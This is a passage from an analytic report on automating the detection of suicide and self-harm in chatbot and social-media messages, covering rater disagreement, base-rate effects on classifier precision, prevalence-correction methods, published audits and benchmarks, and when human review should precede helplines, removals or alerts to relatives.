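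*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for keeping disagreement between raters. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, after practising and discussing the scales for 90 minutes. Their agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed, and replies about attention-deficit disorder the least.

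The differences were consistent. In 96% of the cases where one psychiatrist gave a reply 4 out of 5 for how clearly it stated the chatbot's limits, another gave the same reply a 2. In interviews, the first said suggesting professional help was enough. The second gave high marks only if the reply explicitly stated that it came from an AI, not a professional. Jafari and colleagues argue that both positions are legitimate and that an average of 3 does not represent anyone's clinical judgement.

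They are right about the average, but their example also shows how a clearer rule could help raters agree. A company can decide whether its chatbot must say that it is an AI, and psychiatrists who disagree with the decision could still apply it consistently. The same is true of a content policy, because the platform decides whether a joke about suicide breaks its rules.

Labels for the risk to a post's author are different, because a company can't make a rule that determines whether someone is in danger. If only one of three clinicians sees suicidal thoughts in a post, their disagreement is useful information. A majority vote discards it, but a benchmark that records all three answers can show whether the model is uncertain about the same posts as the clinicians.

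*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't require a single correct answer. The test adds the model to the group of human annotators and measures agreement in the mixed group with Krippendorff's alpha. If agreement is about as high as it was among the people alone, the model differs from them no more than they differ from one another. A model that makes the same mistakes as the group could still pass.

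When a widely viewed post keeps turning up as a violation in the daily samples, Pinterest's policy experts determine whether the policy is ambiguous, the threat is new or the model is wrong. The policy needs new wording only if it is ambiguous.

### What happened to the author

Even perfect agreement among psychiatrists would not show that their labels predict what a writer will do. Krishnan and colleagues say that their labels come with "no outcome data of any kind", and Arnaiz-Rodriguez does not claim that the crisis categories predict anything.

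Experts can agree on a label and still be wrong. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues report that five decades of prediction research achieved an AUC of 0.56 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Their own study linked 83,292 posts to clinical information about the 1,002 people who wrote them, so the labels didn't depend on how a reader interpreted a post.

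Medical records can show what happened later and usually contain more information than social networks have, but they too need interpretation. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) started with 5,167 adult patients whose records contained a code for self-injury. Experts who read the records confirmed that 3,250 of the patients (63%) had attempted suicide. The other cases were accidental, had no suicidal intent or were impossible to verify.

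## Why good test scores still mean many false alarms in live traffic

Even with perfect reference labels, a classifier's test results would depend on how many true cases the test contained. Researchers usually include many suicidal posts in their tests, but in ordinary traffic a classifier may process 2,000 harmless messages for every one it should flag, and it could wrongly flag any of them.

### How rare the cases are

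The best-known figures are for ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) applied the first percentage to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gives the 1.2 million people that Krishnan and colleagues cite.

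The first percentage is a share of users and the second is a share of messages. The message figure is lower even though its definition is wider, covering hints and milder thoughts. Suppose that 100,000 users send 50 messages each in a week (an invented average). Then 0.15% of users is 150 people, and 0.05% of messages is 2,500. Even if those 150 people wrote all 2,500, that would be only about 17 of each person's 50 messages. Social platforms often count views instead. Dobi and colleagues define prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content, so one widely seen post can add more to prevalence than thousands that nobody opened.

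OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change, and that small differences in measurement can greatly affect numbers this low. It also compared the problem to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI did not give the precision or recall of the system behind its estimates, so outsiders can't tell how many of the counted messages were false alarms or how many real cases the system missed.

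In its May 2026 update on safety summaries, OpenAI called such cases uncommon but gave no new percentages. The calculations below use 0.05%, and a different figure would change the results.

### From recall and specificity to precision

Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and s the specificity. Among N messages, Nπ are true cases, and the classifier flags Nπr of them. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and it wrongly flags N(1 − π)(1 − s) of those. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives:

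precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − s))

Recall is calculated only from the true cases and specificity only from the harmless messages, so neither depends directly on how common true cases are. Precision is calculated from both groups, so it depends on their relative sizes.

GPT-4o mini's results on the phone entries that Bloom and colleagues collected supply realistic values: a recall of 0.86 and, with about 1,145 false flags among 170,719 harmless entries, a specificity of 0.9933. The same classifier would produce these results per million messages at different prevalences:

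| Prevalence | True cases | True cases flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 430,000 | 3,350 | 99% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 43,000 | 6,365 | 87% |
| 0.44% | 4,400 | 3,784 | 6,671 | 36% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 430 | 6,697 | 6% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. A flag multiplies the odds that a message is a true case by r / (1 − s), which is about 128 here. That is strong evidence, but at a prevalence of 0.05% the odds are 1 to 1,999 before the flag, so they are only about 1 to 16 after it.

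Even if GPT-4o mini found every case, its precision at 0.05% prevalence would rise only to 7%. To reach 50% at its current recall, it could make no more than 430 false flags in 999,500 harmless messages, which requires a specificity of about 99.96%. That is roughly one false flag per 2,300 harmless messages, and GPT-4o mini made about one per 150. A precision of 90% would require a specificity of about 99.995%.

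Small tests can't measure specificity this precisely. OpenAI's moderation endpoint wrongly flagged one of Nelson and colleagues' 900 routine health messages, and the 95% interval for its true false-alarm rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.62%. At a prevalence of 0.05%, even with perfect recall, the endpoint's precision could be anywhere from about 7% to 95%.

False flags also add up when a company acts on users instead of single messages. Suppose someone sends 100 messages in a week, none of them suicidal, and the classifier's errors are independent. At a specificity of 0.9933, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9933¹⁰⁰, or 49%. At 0.9996 it is still about 4%, many times the 0.15% of users whom OpenAI counted. Real false flags probably cluster in people who joke about dying or write crime novels, so fewer users would be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

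A second classifier can recheck the flagged messages. If it kept 90% of the 430 true flags and rejected 95% of the 6,697 false ones, 387 true flags and 335 false ones would remain. Precision would rise to 54%, and recall would fall from 86% to 77%. The 90% and 95% rates are invented, and 95% may be hard to achieve because the only harmless messages the second classifier receives are those the first one wrongly flagged. An operator would have to measure its specificity on those messages, since a test on ordinary traffic would overstate it.

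### Whether error rates carry over

The 6% figure holds if GPT-4o mini has the same recall and specificity on ChatGPT messages as on the phone entries of 22 high-risk teenagers. The model might do better because requests for recipes or code are easy to recognise as harmless, but it might do worse on long pasted texts, such as a novel chapter in which someone dies.

The two labels also differ, since Bloom and colleagues' label included jokes about suicide, while OpenAI looked for signs of ideation or intent. A classifier that followed the first definition would also flag jokes in ChatGPT traffic. Most of those flags would presumably be wrong under OpenAI's definition, and those errors alone could push precision below 6%.

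Another part of the same study partly tests the assumption. Bloom and colleagues ran their word list on 54,221 entries from 30 younger, lower-risk participants aged 8 to 16. Staff found only 34 suicide-related entries, a prevalence of 0.06%. The list's F1 fell from 0.68 in the older group to 0.40, which the team attributed mainly to the lower prevalence.

That explanation gets the direction right, but the error rates also changed. With its earlier recall and specificity, the list would have made about 154 false flags and had an F1 of about 0.27. Its actual F1 of 0.40 allows at most about 100 false flags, even if the list found all 34 cases, so its false-alarm rate was at least about a third lower than in the older group. Precision still fell from 57% to roughly 25% to 30%, assuming the list found at least 60% of the cases. With so few cases, some of the difference could be due to chance (the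 95% interval for F1 was 0.28 to 0.54).

So 6% is a rough guide to how low precision can get. Prevalence also varies within a single service. In Bloom and colleagues' data, suicide-related text was more common in social apps and after midnight. If the error rates stay the same, a flag raised at 3 a.m. is more likely to be correct than one at noon.

### Why misses are harder to count

To estimate precision, a company can have people read a few hundred randomly chosen flags. Misses are harder to find because they are scattered among the unflagged messages. With a recall of 0.86 and a prevalence of 0.05%, the classifier misses 70 cases per million messages, or about one in every 14,000 unflagged messages. Someone who read 1,000 random unflagged messages would have about a 7% chance of finding a miss.

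Finding none still sets a limit on how many there can be. If a share q of the unflagged messages are true cases, the chance that n random ones contain no case is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Suppose a company wants to show that its classifier misses fewer than 10% of cases. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the missed cases must make up less than 0.005% of messages. Setting 3/n equal to 0.00005 gives n = 60,000, so people would have to read about 60,000 unflagged messages and find no missed cases.

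A good classifier would usually fail that test. If it missed only 5% of cases, a sample of 60,000 would contain 1.5 missed cases on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 22%. If the sample contained one missed case, the upper bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the company would need a sample of roughly 95,000 to make the same claim.

The calculation also assumes the 0.05% figure is correct, although an imperfect system produced it. A company can avoid relying on that figure by counting its own confirmed flags and checking a sample of unflagged messages. If reviewers confirm 430 flags per million messages and find no cases among 60,000 unflagged messages, the classifier missed at most about 50 cases per million, and its recall is at least 430 / 480, or about 90%.

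All this assumes that the readers make no mistakes. A reader who wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 would report about 60 nonexistent misses in the sample. A second reader could check those 60, but neither reader would recheck a veiled message that the first had marked harmless.

Meta has the same difficulty with its public figures. For a fairly common violation like adult nudity, it can give a range, such as 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views. For violations that people rarely see, it gives only an upper limit, because a precise figure would take a very large sample. It also acknowledges that its labellers sometimes miss violations and sometimes mark acceptable content as violating.

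The 3/n rule also applies to false alarms. To show that specificity is at least 99.96%, a tester needs about 7,000 harmless messages with no false flags.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

To audit Ash, the therapy chatbot, Stamatis and colleagues randomly chose 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. Because reading all 20,000 would take a lot of work, they had two clinical psychologists read only the conversations that a language model judge had flagged and Ash's own safety classifier had not.

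| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that had to raise a concern | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Conversations the psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed all 80 confirmed cases, but in 77 of them the chatbot gave the user crisis resources such as a helpline. This is an advantage of having two systems. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of danger, then used only the code. The classifier didn't flag it, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered help.

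The three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts. In one, the only sign was an abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no number. In the third, it helped the urge pass but didn't mention a crisis service, though the user had received crisis service details a week earlier. Stamatis and colleagues call these edge cases, a fair description of at least the last two.

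They divide the three failures by the 800 conversations the judge flagged and report an end-to-end failure rate of 0.38%. This is a lower bound, as they point out, because no psychologist read the 19,200 conversations the judge had not flagged. A veiled disclosure that both the judge and the classifier missed would never reach a person, and both are likely to miss the same kind of wording. If the psychologists had also read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from those 19,200 and found no cases, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 19 of the 19,200 contained one.

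The denominator is also a poor choice. The 800 conversations include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk, so a judge that raised more false alarms would have made Ash's failure rate look lower. A rate per real case is more informative. At most 536 of the 800 were real cases, which counts the 80 confirmed cases and assumes that all 456 the classifier had also flagged were real. So at least 0.56% of the known cases got no crisis resources, and the classifier alone missed at least 15%.

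The December results don't show an improvement either. The judge flagged 5.8% of conversations in September and 2.2% in December, but under the stricter December rule, nobody read the conversations that the judge had marked as concerning in only one or two readings. A chat that ends with an ambiguous abbreviation could easily be one of those.

The psychologists' review seems to be the most reliable part of the audit. They agreed on 97% of the conversations they reviewed, and about a quarter of those were true cases, so Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.9. A third psychologist settled the disagreements.

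Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, and the team chose the judge, the rules and the definition of failure. They also measured only misses, so the audit doesn't show how many users saw a crisis banner they didn't need. Stamatis and colleagues say future studies should measure this.

### Correcting a prevalence estimate

Counting flags is a bad way to measure how common suicidal messages are. With a recall of 0.86, a specificity of 0.9933 and a true prevalence of 0.05%, the classifier flags 0.713% of messages, about 14 times the true rate. Careful sampling doesn't solve this if a model does the labelling. The inverse weights that Dobi and colleagues use correct for uneven sampling, but not for the model's labelling errors.

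Statisticians have had a correction for such mistakes since 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. The flagged share p is made up of true flags and false ones:

p = rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the corrected estimate:

π = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.00713 + 0.9933 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.9933 − 1), or 0.05%, which matches the true value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to labels from language models. Researchers don't know r and s exactly, so they estimate them from a calibration set, a batch of items that people have also labelled.

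For something this rare, the estimate of s has to be extremely accurate. Suppose the calibration set gives a specificity of 99.28% when the true value is 99.33%, an error of 0.05 percentage points. By the formula, 0.72% of harmless messages should then be flagged, which is more than the 0.713% of all messages that were actually flagged, so the estimated prevalence is about −0.009%. An equal error in the other direction gives an estimate of 0.11%, more than double the correct value.

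Errors in recall affect the estimate far less than errors in specificity. If the calibration set gave a recall of 0.76 instead of 0.86, the estimate would rise only from 0.050% to 0.057%. Nearly all calibration effort is therefore better spent on harmless messages, and estimating specificity to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 100,000 of them. Bloom and colleagues had 170,719, but even that may not be enough, because they came from only 22 teenagers and entries by the same person aren't independent.

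*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when its denominator, r + s − 1, is small, as it is for a classifier that does little better than guessing. The three systems that Kim and colleagues ran on therapy transcripts had balanced accuracies of 0.51 to 0.53, which makes the denominator 0.02 to 0.06. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share would then move the estimate by roughly 17 to 50 points.

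Prediction-powered inference doesn't need to know recall or specificity. It combines the model's labels on a large set of messages with human labels on a smaller random sample, and uses that sample to correct the model's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that the resulting confidence intervals are valid whatever model supplies the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a form with an adjustable weight, λ:

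π̂ = (λ/U) Σ g + (1/L) Σ (Y − λg)

The first sum covers U messages that only the model has labelled, and the second covers L messages that people have labelled too. The model's label is g and the human label is Y, each 1 for a case and 0 otherwise. If λ is 1, the estimate is the model's flagged share plus its average error in the human-labelled sample. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the model's labels are biased.

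Suppose the model flags 0.713% of a million messages. People label another 50,000 randomly chosen messages and find 25 cases (0.050%), while the model flags 360 of the same 50,000 (0.720%). With λ at 1, the estimated share of true cases is 0.713% + 0.050% − 0.720% = 0.043%.

This estimate is unbiased but very noisy, because the model's false flags vary much more from sample to sample than the few real cases do. Its standard error is about 0.038 percentage points, almost four times the 0.010 from the human labels alone. A well-chosen λ guarantees that the estimate is no noisier than the human labels alone. Here the best λ is about 0.06, which gives the model almost no weight.

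The false alarms that make single flags unreliable also make the model less useful for counting. When a category is rare, the label is yes-or-no, and the model labels many more messages than humans do, the share of human labelling saved is roughly recall times precision. With this classifier, that is 0.86 × 0.06, or about 5%. In Bloom and colleagues' data, where precision was 36%, it would be about 31%.

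The two methods also differ in whether a company can reuse its human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* considers a judge that grades answers from several models. Under Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set can in principle work for all the models if the judge's error rates stay the same. A refined version of prediction-powered inference needs human labels on each model's own answers. A platform that switches from classifying teenagers' messages to classifying adults' messages must similarly either assume that the error rates stay the same or pay for a new labeled sample.

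A company can get a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels by reading flagged messages more often than unflagged ones, much as Dobi and colleagues do with risk scores. In the example of a million messages, people could read all 7,127 that the model flagged and about 43,000 random unflagged ones. The standard error would fall to about 0.004 points, less than half the error from labeling 50,000 messages chosen at random. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the messages the model missed, since the 43,000 unflagged messages would include only about three of them.

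## Which tasks automated labels can take over from manual review

"Manual review" covers several tasks, and the harm a wrong label can do differs greatly between them. A flag that is right 6% of the time may be good enough for showing someone a helpline number, but not for phoning their mother. This table lists six tasks, roughly from the least harmful error to the most harmful. Leaving people out means that nobody reads an item before the system acts on it. People would still write the policy and label the samples that test it.

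| Task | Error that matters most | Evidence that would justify leaving people out |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a research or evaluation set | Errors that all lean the same way | Agreement with experts about as high as the experts' agreement with one another, on a random sample of the same data |
| Estimating a trend | A change in the error rate between two periods | New human labels in each period |
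| Showing a helpline | A miss | High recall on indirect and coded messages, with few repeated banners for people who don't need them |
| Ranking a review queue | An urgent case placed too low | High recall among the items that reviewers reach in time |
| Removing content | Removal of a permitted disclosure, or a miss if the text encourages suicide or gives instructions | High precision on permitted posts about suicide, and high recall on violations, against independent labels |
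| Alerting a relative or the emergency services | Both | A live trial that counts wrong alerts, missed emergencies and what happened to the people involved |

### Research labels and trends

Model labels are easiest to defend in research, because no single label decides what happens to anyone and the researchers can measure the errors. Some projects would be impossible without them. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 chatbots on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation had its own yes-or-no criteria for a good reply, which clinicians had rewritten from a model's drafts. There were about 6,900 criteria in all, so testing each chatbot three times required more than half a million judgements.

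Three language models made the labels by majority vote, and three clinicians checked the vote by independently labelling a sample of 2,908 judgements. The majority vote agreed with individual clinicians more (an average kappa of 0.73) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). Rein and colleagues had used the same clinician labels to pick the best of 455 trios of models, but agreement was almost as high (0.726) when they tested the selection on held-out conversations. Rein and colleagues don't conclude that the models are more expert than the clinicians, because a majority of three is naturally more consistent than one person.

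This is good evidence for that task, grading replies against detailed criteria, but not for every label the team wanted. The team also asked clinicians to judge safety turn by turn, and the clinicians' labels were too unreliable to use. A model could have produced turn-by-turn labels, but without reliable clinician labels to compare them with, nobody could have checked them.

*Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much the choice of sample matters. The researchers wanted to find self-harm in the notes of an English mental health trust without sending patients' data to an outside company, so they ran Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, on one modest graphics processor inside the trust's own secure system. They prompted the model to decide whether a note described an actual act of self-harm and, if so, whether it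 had happened within the previous 90 days. Thoughts, plans and threats didn't count.

The researchers chose 1,000 patients at random and had a smaller model from the same family, Gemma 3 4B, pick out notes that might mention self-harm. It picked 11,655, far more than the annotators could read, so the team drew 1,352 of those at random. Two experts labelled them. The team refined the prompt on part of this set and tested it on 268 notes from other patients:

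| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm present | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Self-harm absent | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Recent (within 90 days) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Older than 90 days | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Time unknown | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

(The abstract gives the first recall as 0.92.)

The model detected self-harm about as consistently as one would hope, given that the two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.86. It was much worse at identifying when the self-harm happened, which matters more to a clinician deciding whom to see this week. It missed about 13 of the 51 notes on recent self-harm. On the simpler task of separating recent self-harm from everything else, RoBERTa, a small classifier trained on 1,084 labelled notes, found 82% of the recent cases and Gemma found 72%.

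The 0.91 recall covers only notes that the smaller model had already picked. Nobody read the notes it passed over, so its own recall is unknown. The trust held about 119 notes per patient, which suggests that the 1,000 patients had roughly 107,000 unpicked notes. At most 31% of the 11,655 picked notes, or about 3,600, described self-harm. If, hypothetically, one in 100 of the unpicked notes also did, the smaller model would have missed about 1,070, and the two models together would have found only about 70% of the notes describing self-harm. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen unpicked notes would have given a rough estimate of the true rate. Kormilitzin and colleagues recommend adding a truly random sample in future work. They also want a person to review every output before anyone takes clinical action on it.

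A constant error distorts a trend less than a changing one. A classifier that always misses 14% of cases can still show that cases have doubled. But with a recall of 0.86, a specificity of 99.33% and a true prevalence of 0.05%, a doubling of prevalence would raise the share of flagged messages by 0.043 percentage points. The share would rise by the same amount if prevalence stayed flat and specificity fell from 99.33% to 99.29%, which a popular film about suicide could easily cause.

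The problem also occurs in hospital records, where Gemma sometimes mistook standard risk-assessment wording for a description of an act of self-harm. A trust that introduced a new form could therefore appear to have a rise in cases. An analyst needs new human labels from before and after such a change, because validating once at the start of a project isn't enough.

### Showing a helpline

Human review before showing a helpline banner makes little sense, because a helpline is most useful while the person is still in the conversation. The company mainly has to decide how many unnecessary banners it will accept to reach one more person who needs help.

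According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from the Claude chatbot triggers a crisis helpline banner, and the company would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. Users can dismiss the banner without consequences for their account. After the banner appears, it isn't shown again for about two hours.

The banner's scope is unusually wide. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm covers users who want to help someone else and fiction that centres on these themes. The company's post on user wellbeing describes a small classifier that flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios. A banner in the middle of a short story about suicide is therefore correct under Anthropic's rule, and the classifier doesn't have to distinguish fiction from real intent. The two-hour gap between banners limits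 the interruption, so a novelist who works for six hours would see about three.

This design is convincing, but the three documents don't report the classifier's recall or precision, so readers can't judge from them how many people in distress never see the banner. They also don't report how many users follow the link.

Keeping the banner separate from the chatbot's reply is useful because the banner then appears whenever the classifier flags a conversation, whatever the chatbot writes. In Rein and colleagues' tests, 35.3% of the conversations in which a chatbot met every criterion for recognising a crisis lacked at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for, such as a particular crisis service. Most of those still offered some way to reach a person, but 18% offered none in the final reply.

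Senate Bill 243, the California law described earlier, already requires companion chatbots to provide referrals to a crisis service. Krishnan and colleagues argue that because the law also requires measuring suicidal ideation, distinguishing passive distress from active planning is a matter of compliance. That goes further than the sentence they quote from the law, which doesn't mention levels of severity or whether a person or a model should do the measuring. Operators must start sending annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027.

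### Ranking and filtering the review queue

In *Implementing effective moderation for self-harm and suicide content*, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans advises companies never to rely on AI alone and to use it to prioritise content for human moderators. However, the same page lists some tasks that software might do by itself, such as closing false reports and blocking the upload of images already known to be harmful. The charity seems to object to systems with no human moderation, while accepting some automatic decisions.

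Ranking keeps the safeguard of a human decision on every item only if reviewers reach the end of the queue. If 10,800 items arrive each day and staff can read 5,000, the 5,800 ranked lowest go unread. A platform should therefore measure how many of the urgent cases its staff read in time. Krishnan and colleagues propose a related measure for their next study, precision at a fixed number of alerts with realistic prevalence, because it indicates how quickly reviewers will tire of false alarms.

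The usual way to shorten the queue is a cascade, in which a stricter second check goes through whatever a cheap first pass flags. Suppose that a service handles 10 million messages a day, 0.05% of them true cases, and that the first pass has the recall and specificity that GPT-4o mini achieved on teenagers' phone entries (0.86 and 0.9933). Suppose also that the second check keeps 95% of the true cases it receives and rejects 90% of the false ones:

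| Stage | True cases | Harmless messages | Total | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 | – | – |
| Flagged by the first pass | 4,300 | about 67,000 | about 71,300 | 6% | 86% |
| Kept by the second check | 4,085 | about 6,700 | about 10,800 | 38% | 82% |

If a review takes two minutes and the service wants to clear each flag within an hour, the second check cuts the number of reviewers needed at any time from about 99 to about 15. The service would need more at night, when suicidal messages are more common.

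In terms of odds, each stage multiplies what came before:

final odds = 1/1,999 × 0.86/0.0067 × 0.95/0.10 = 0.61

Odds of 0.61 to 1 correspond to a precision of 38%. If the 90% was measured on ordinary messages, the last factor is correct only if the two checks make independent errors.

The two checks rarely make independent errors. Both read the same text, so a sarcastic joke that misled the first is likely to mislead the second. They may also share training data or apply the same policy, with the same vague sentence in it. Kormilitzin and colleagues raise this concern about their own study, since two models from one family may have the same biases about what resembles self-harm. If the second check rejected only 60% of the false flags, about 30,900 would remain in the queue, nearly three times as many, and precision would be 13%.

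Shared errors reduce recall less at the second stage, because the true cases that the first pass catches tend to be the more obvious ones. The second check may keep more than 95% of them, but it can't recover the 700 that the first pass missed.

An operator can make the two checks' errors less alike by giving the second check new information, such as earlier messages in the conversation, or by using a model from a different company. Adding a second copy of the same model with a stricter prompt will probably help less. The operator can easily measure the result directly by having people label a few hundred of the cascade's final flags.

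Random audits should cover both groups of unread messages, those the first pass leaves unflagged and those the second check discards. The second check discards about 60,500 messages a day, of which 215 are true cases, or one in 280. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of them will find three or four cases, so a modest daily sample is enough to monitor this check. Cases are so much rarer among the messages the first pass leaves unflagged that reading 1,000 of those will usually turn up none. To monitor the first pass, the service has to pool samples over months or find cases in other ways, such as through user reports.

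### Removing content

Removal is harder to automate because errors in either direction hurt someone. Wrong removals silence people who disclose suicidal thoughts. If a system leaves up a reply that urges a suicidal person to attempt suicide, that person may read it within minutes, long before a moderator does.

A platform doesn't have to choose between automatic removal and full manual review. It can set two thresholds and send only the cases between them to a person. As before, let p be the probability of a violation, M the cost of a miss and W the cost of a wrong action. Let H be the cost of a human review, and assume that the reviewer is always right. Leaving the post up costs p × M on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × W. A review is worth its price when it costs less than either:

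H/M < p < 1 − H/W

With H set to 1 and invented values for the rest, the same rule gives very different results for different actions:

| Action | W | M | Range of p that goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline | 0.1 | 100 | None |
| Removing a post | 20 | 50 | 2% to 95% |
| Alerting a relative | 500 | 1,000 | 0.1% to 99.8% |

No item is worth sending to a person if the harm from a wrong action is smaller than the burden of a review. If the harm is hundreds of times larger, a person should see almost everything before the system acts. Like the earlier rule for flagging, this rule depends on accurate probabilities. It also sends only doubtful cases to people. If the model gives a coded message a near-zero probability of being harmful, only a random audit would bring it to anyone's attention.

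How far the upper threshold can come down depends on how models compare with moderators. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared the two on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The authors work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content, and the task was to recognise videos about drugs, alcohol and tobacco, about death, injury and war, or for children. None of the categories was self-harm. The models worked zero-shot, answering a series of yes-or-no questions about the first minute of each video:

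| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost of 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash missed no more videos than the human reviewers did, but it raised roughly 150 false alarms, compared with about 16 for the reviewers. That makes it a good candidate for the first pass of a cascade, where a later stage can correct false alarms, but a bad one for automatic removal. GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms but missed more videos, and it found only 64% of those about death, injury and war.

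The reviewers' seven-point advantage over the models is probably smaller than it looks. Their score came from a senior colleague who checked a sample of their labels. Someone checking a label usually sees it before making their own judgment and may let a doubtful one pass, a benefit the models didn't get. A fair test would compare the reviewers' and the models' labels with those of people who had seen neither. The models are also old by now, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

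All the models wrongly put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category, apparently because of the word "addiction". But they correctly classified a clip about a fictional serial killer that a reviewer had mislabeled.

For self-harm, it makes sense to start with narrow violations that have few innocent readings, such as exact copies of images that moderators have already removed. Posts that disclose suicidal thoughts should come last. Before automating removal for the cases in between, a platform should test the model on a large set of permitted posts about suicide, because high precision on general traffic could mask frequent errors on those posts. It can also use a reversible measure first, such as hiding a suspected violation for an hour while a moderator reviews it. This protects readers immediately and limits how long a mistake lasts.

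### Alerting a relative or the emergency services

OpenAI has automated the detection of possible emergencies but not the decision to tell someone. According to *Introducing parental controls*, when OpenAI's systems detect potential harm to a teenager, a small team of specially trained people reviews the case. OpenAI contacts the parents if there are signs of acute distress.

In May 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to adults with a feature described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch first. Trained reviewers then assess the situation, and ChatGPT notifies the contact only if the reviewers share the concern. OpenAI says that every notification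 gets this review and that it aims to finish the review in under an hour. The notification gives a general reason but does not include the conversation. OpenAI's help page *Being someone's trusted contact* also describes automated detection followed by human review.

The best argument for removing the reviewer is that an hour is a long time to wait when someone has written that they plan to harm themselves tonight. OpenAI's design partly addresses this by sending the user an automatic message without waiting for the review. The review delays only the disclosure of private information to another person, which can't be undone.

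Human review protects people from wrong alerts but cannot catch cases that never reach the reviewers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media in October 2026, suggests there may be many such cases. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

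The Youth AI Safety Institute, which receives some of its funding from the AI industry, infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what a teenager has just said. Its results fit that explanation, but it's also possible that the classifier didn't flag the messages, or that reviewers saw them and decided against an alert. Two alerts in 450 prompts would measure recall only if every prompt called for an alert. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how many cases its system sends to reviewers and how many of those result in alerts.

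The feature also reaches only people who have set it up, so better classification wouldn't help a user who never named a contact. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup may be a challenge for someone in crisis.

Calling the emergency services is riskier still. Krishnan and colleagues warn that too strong a response can lead to an unwarranted involuntary evaluation, and that too weak a response can miss the short period when a quick evaluation and restricted access to means save lives. None of the tests of prompted classifiers described here followed people after an alert, so they can't show whether automatic alerts would save more people than they harm. Until there is such evidence, a trained person should decide whether to call.

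### Costs, reviewers and the case for fuller automation

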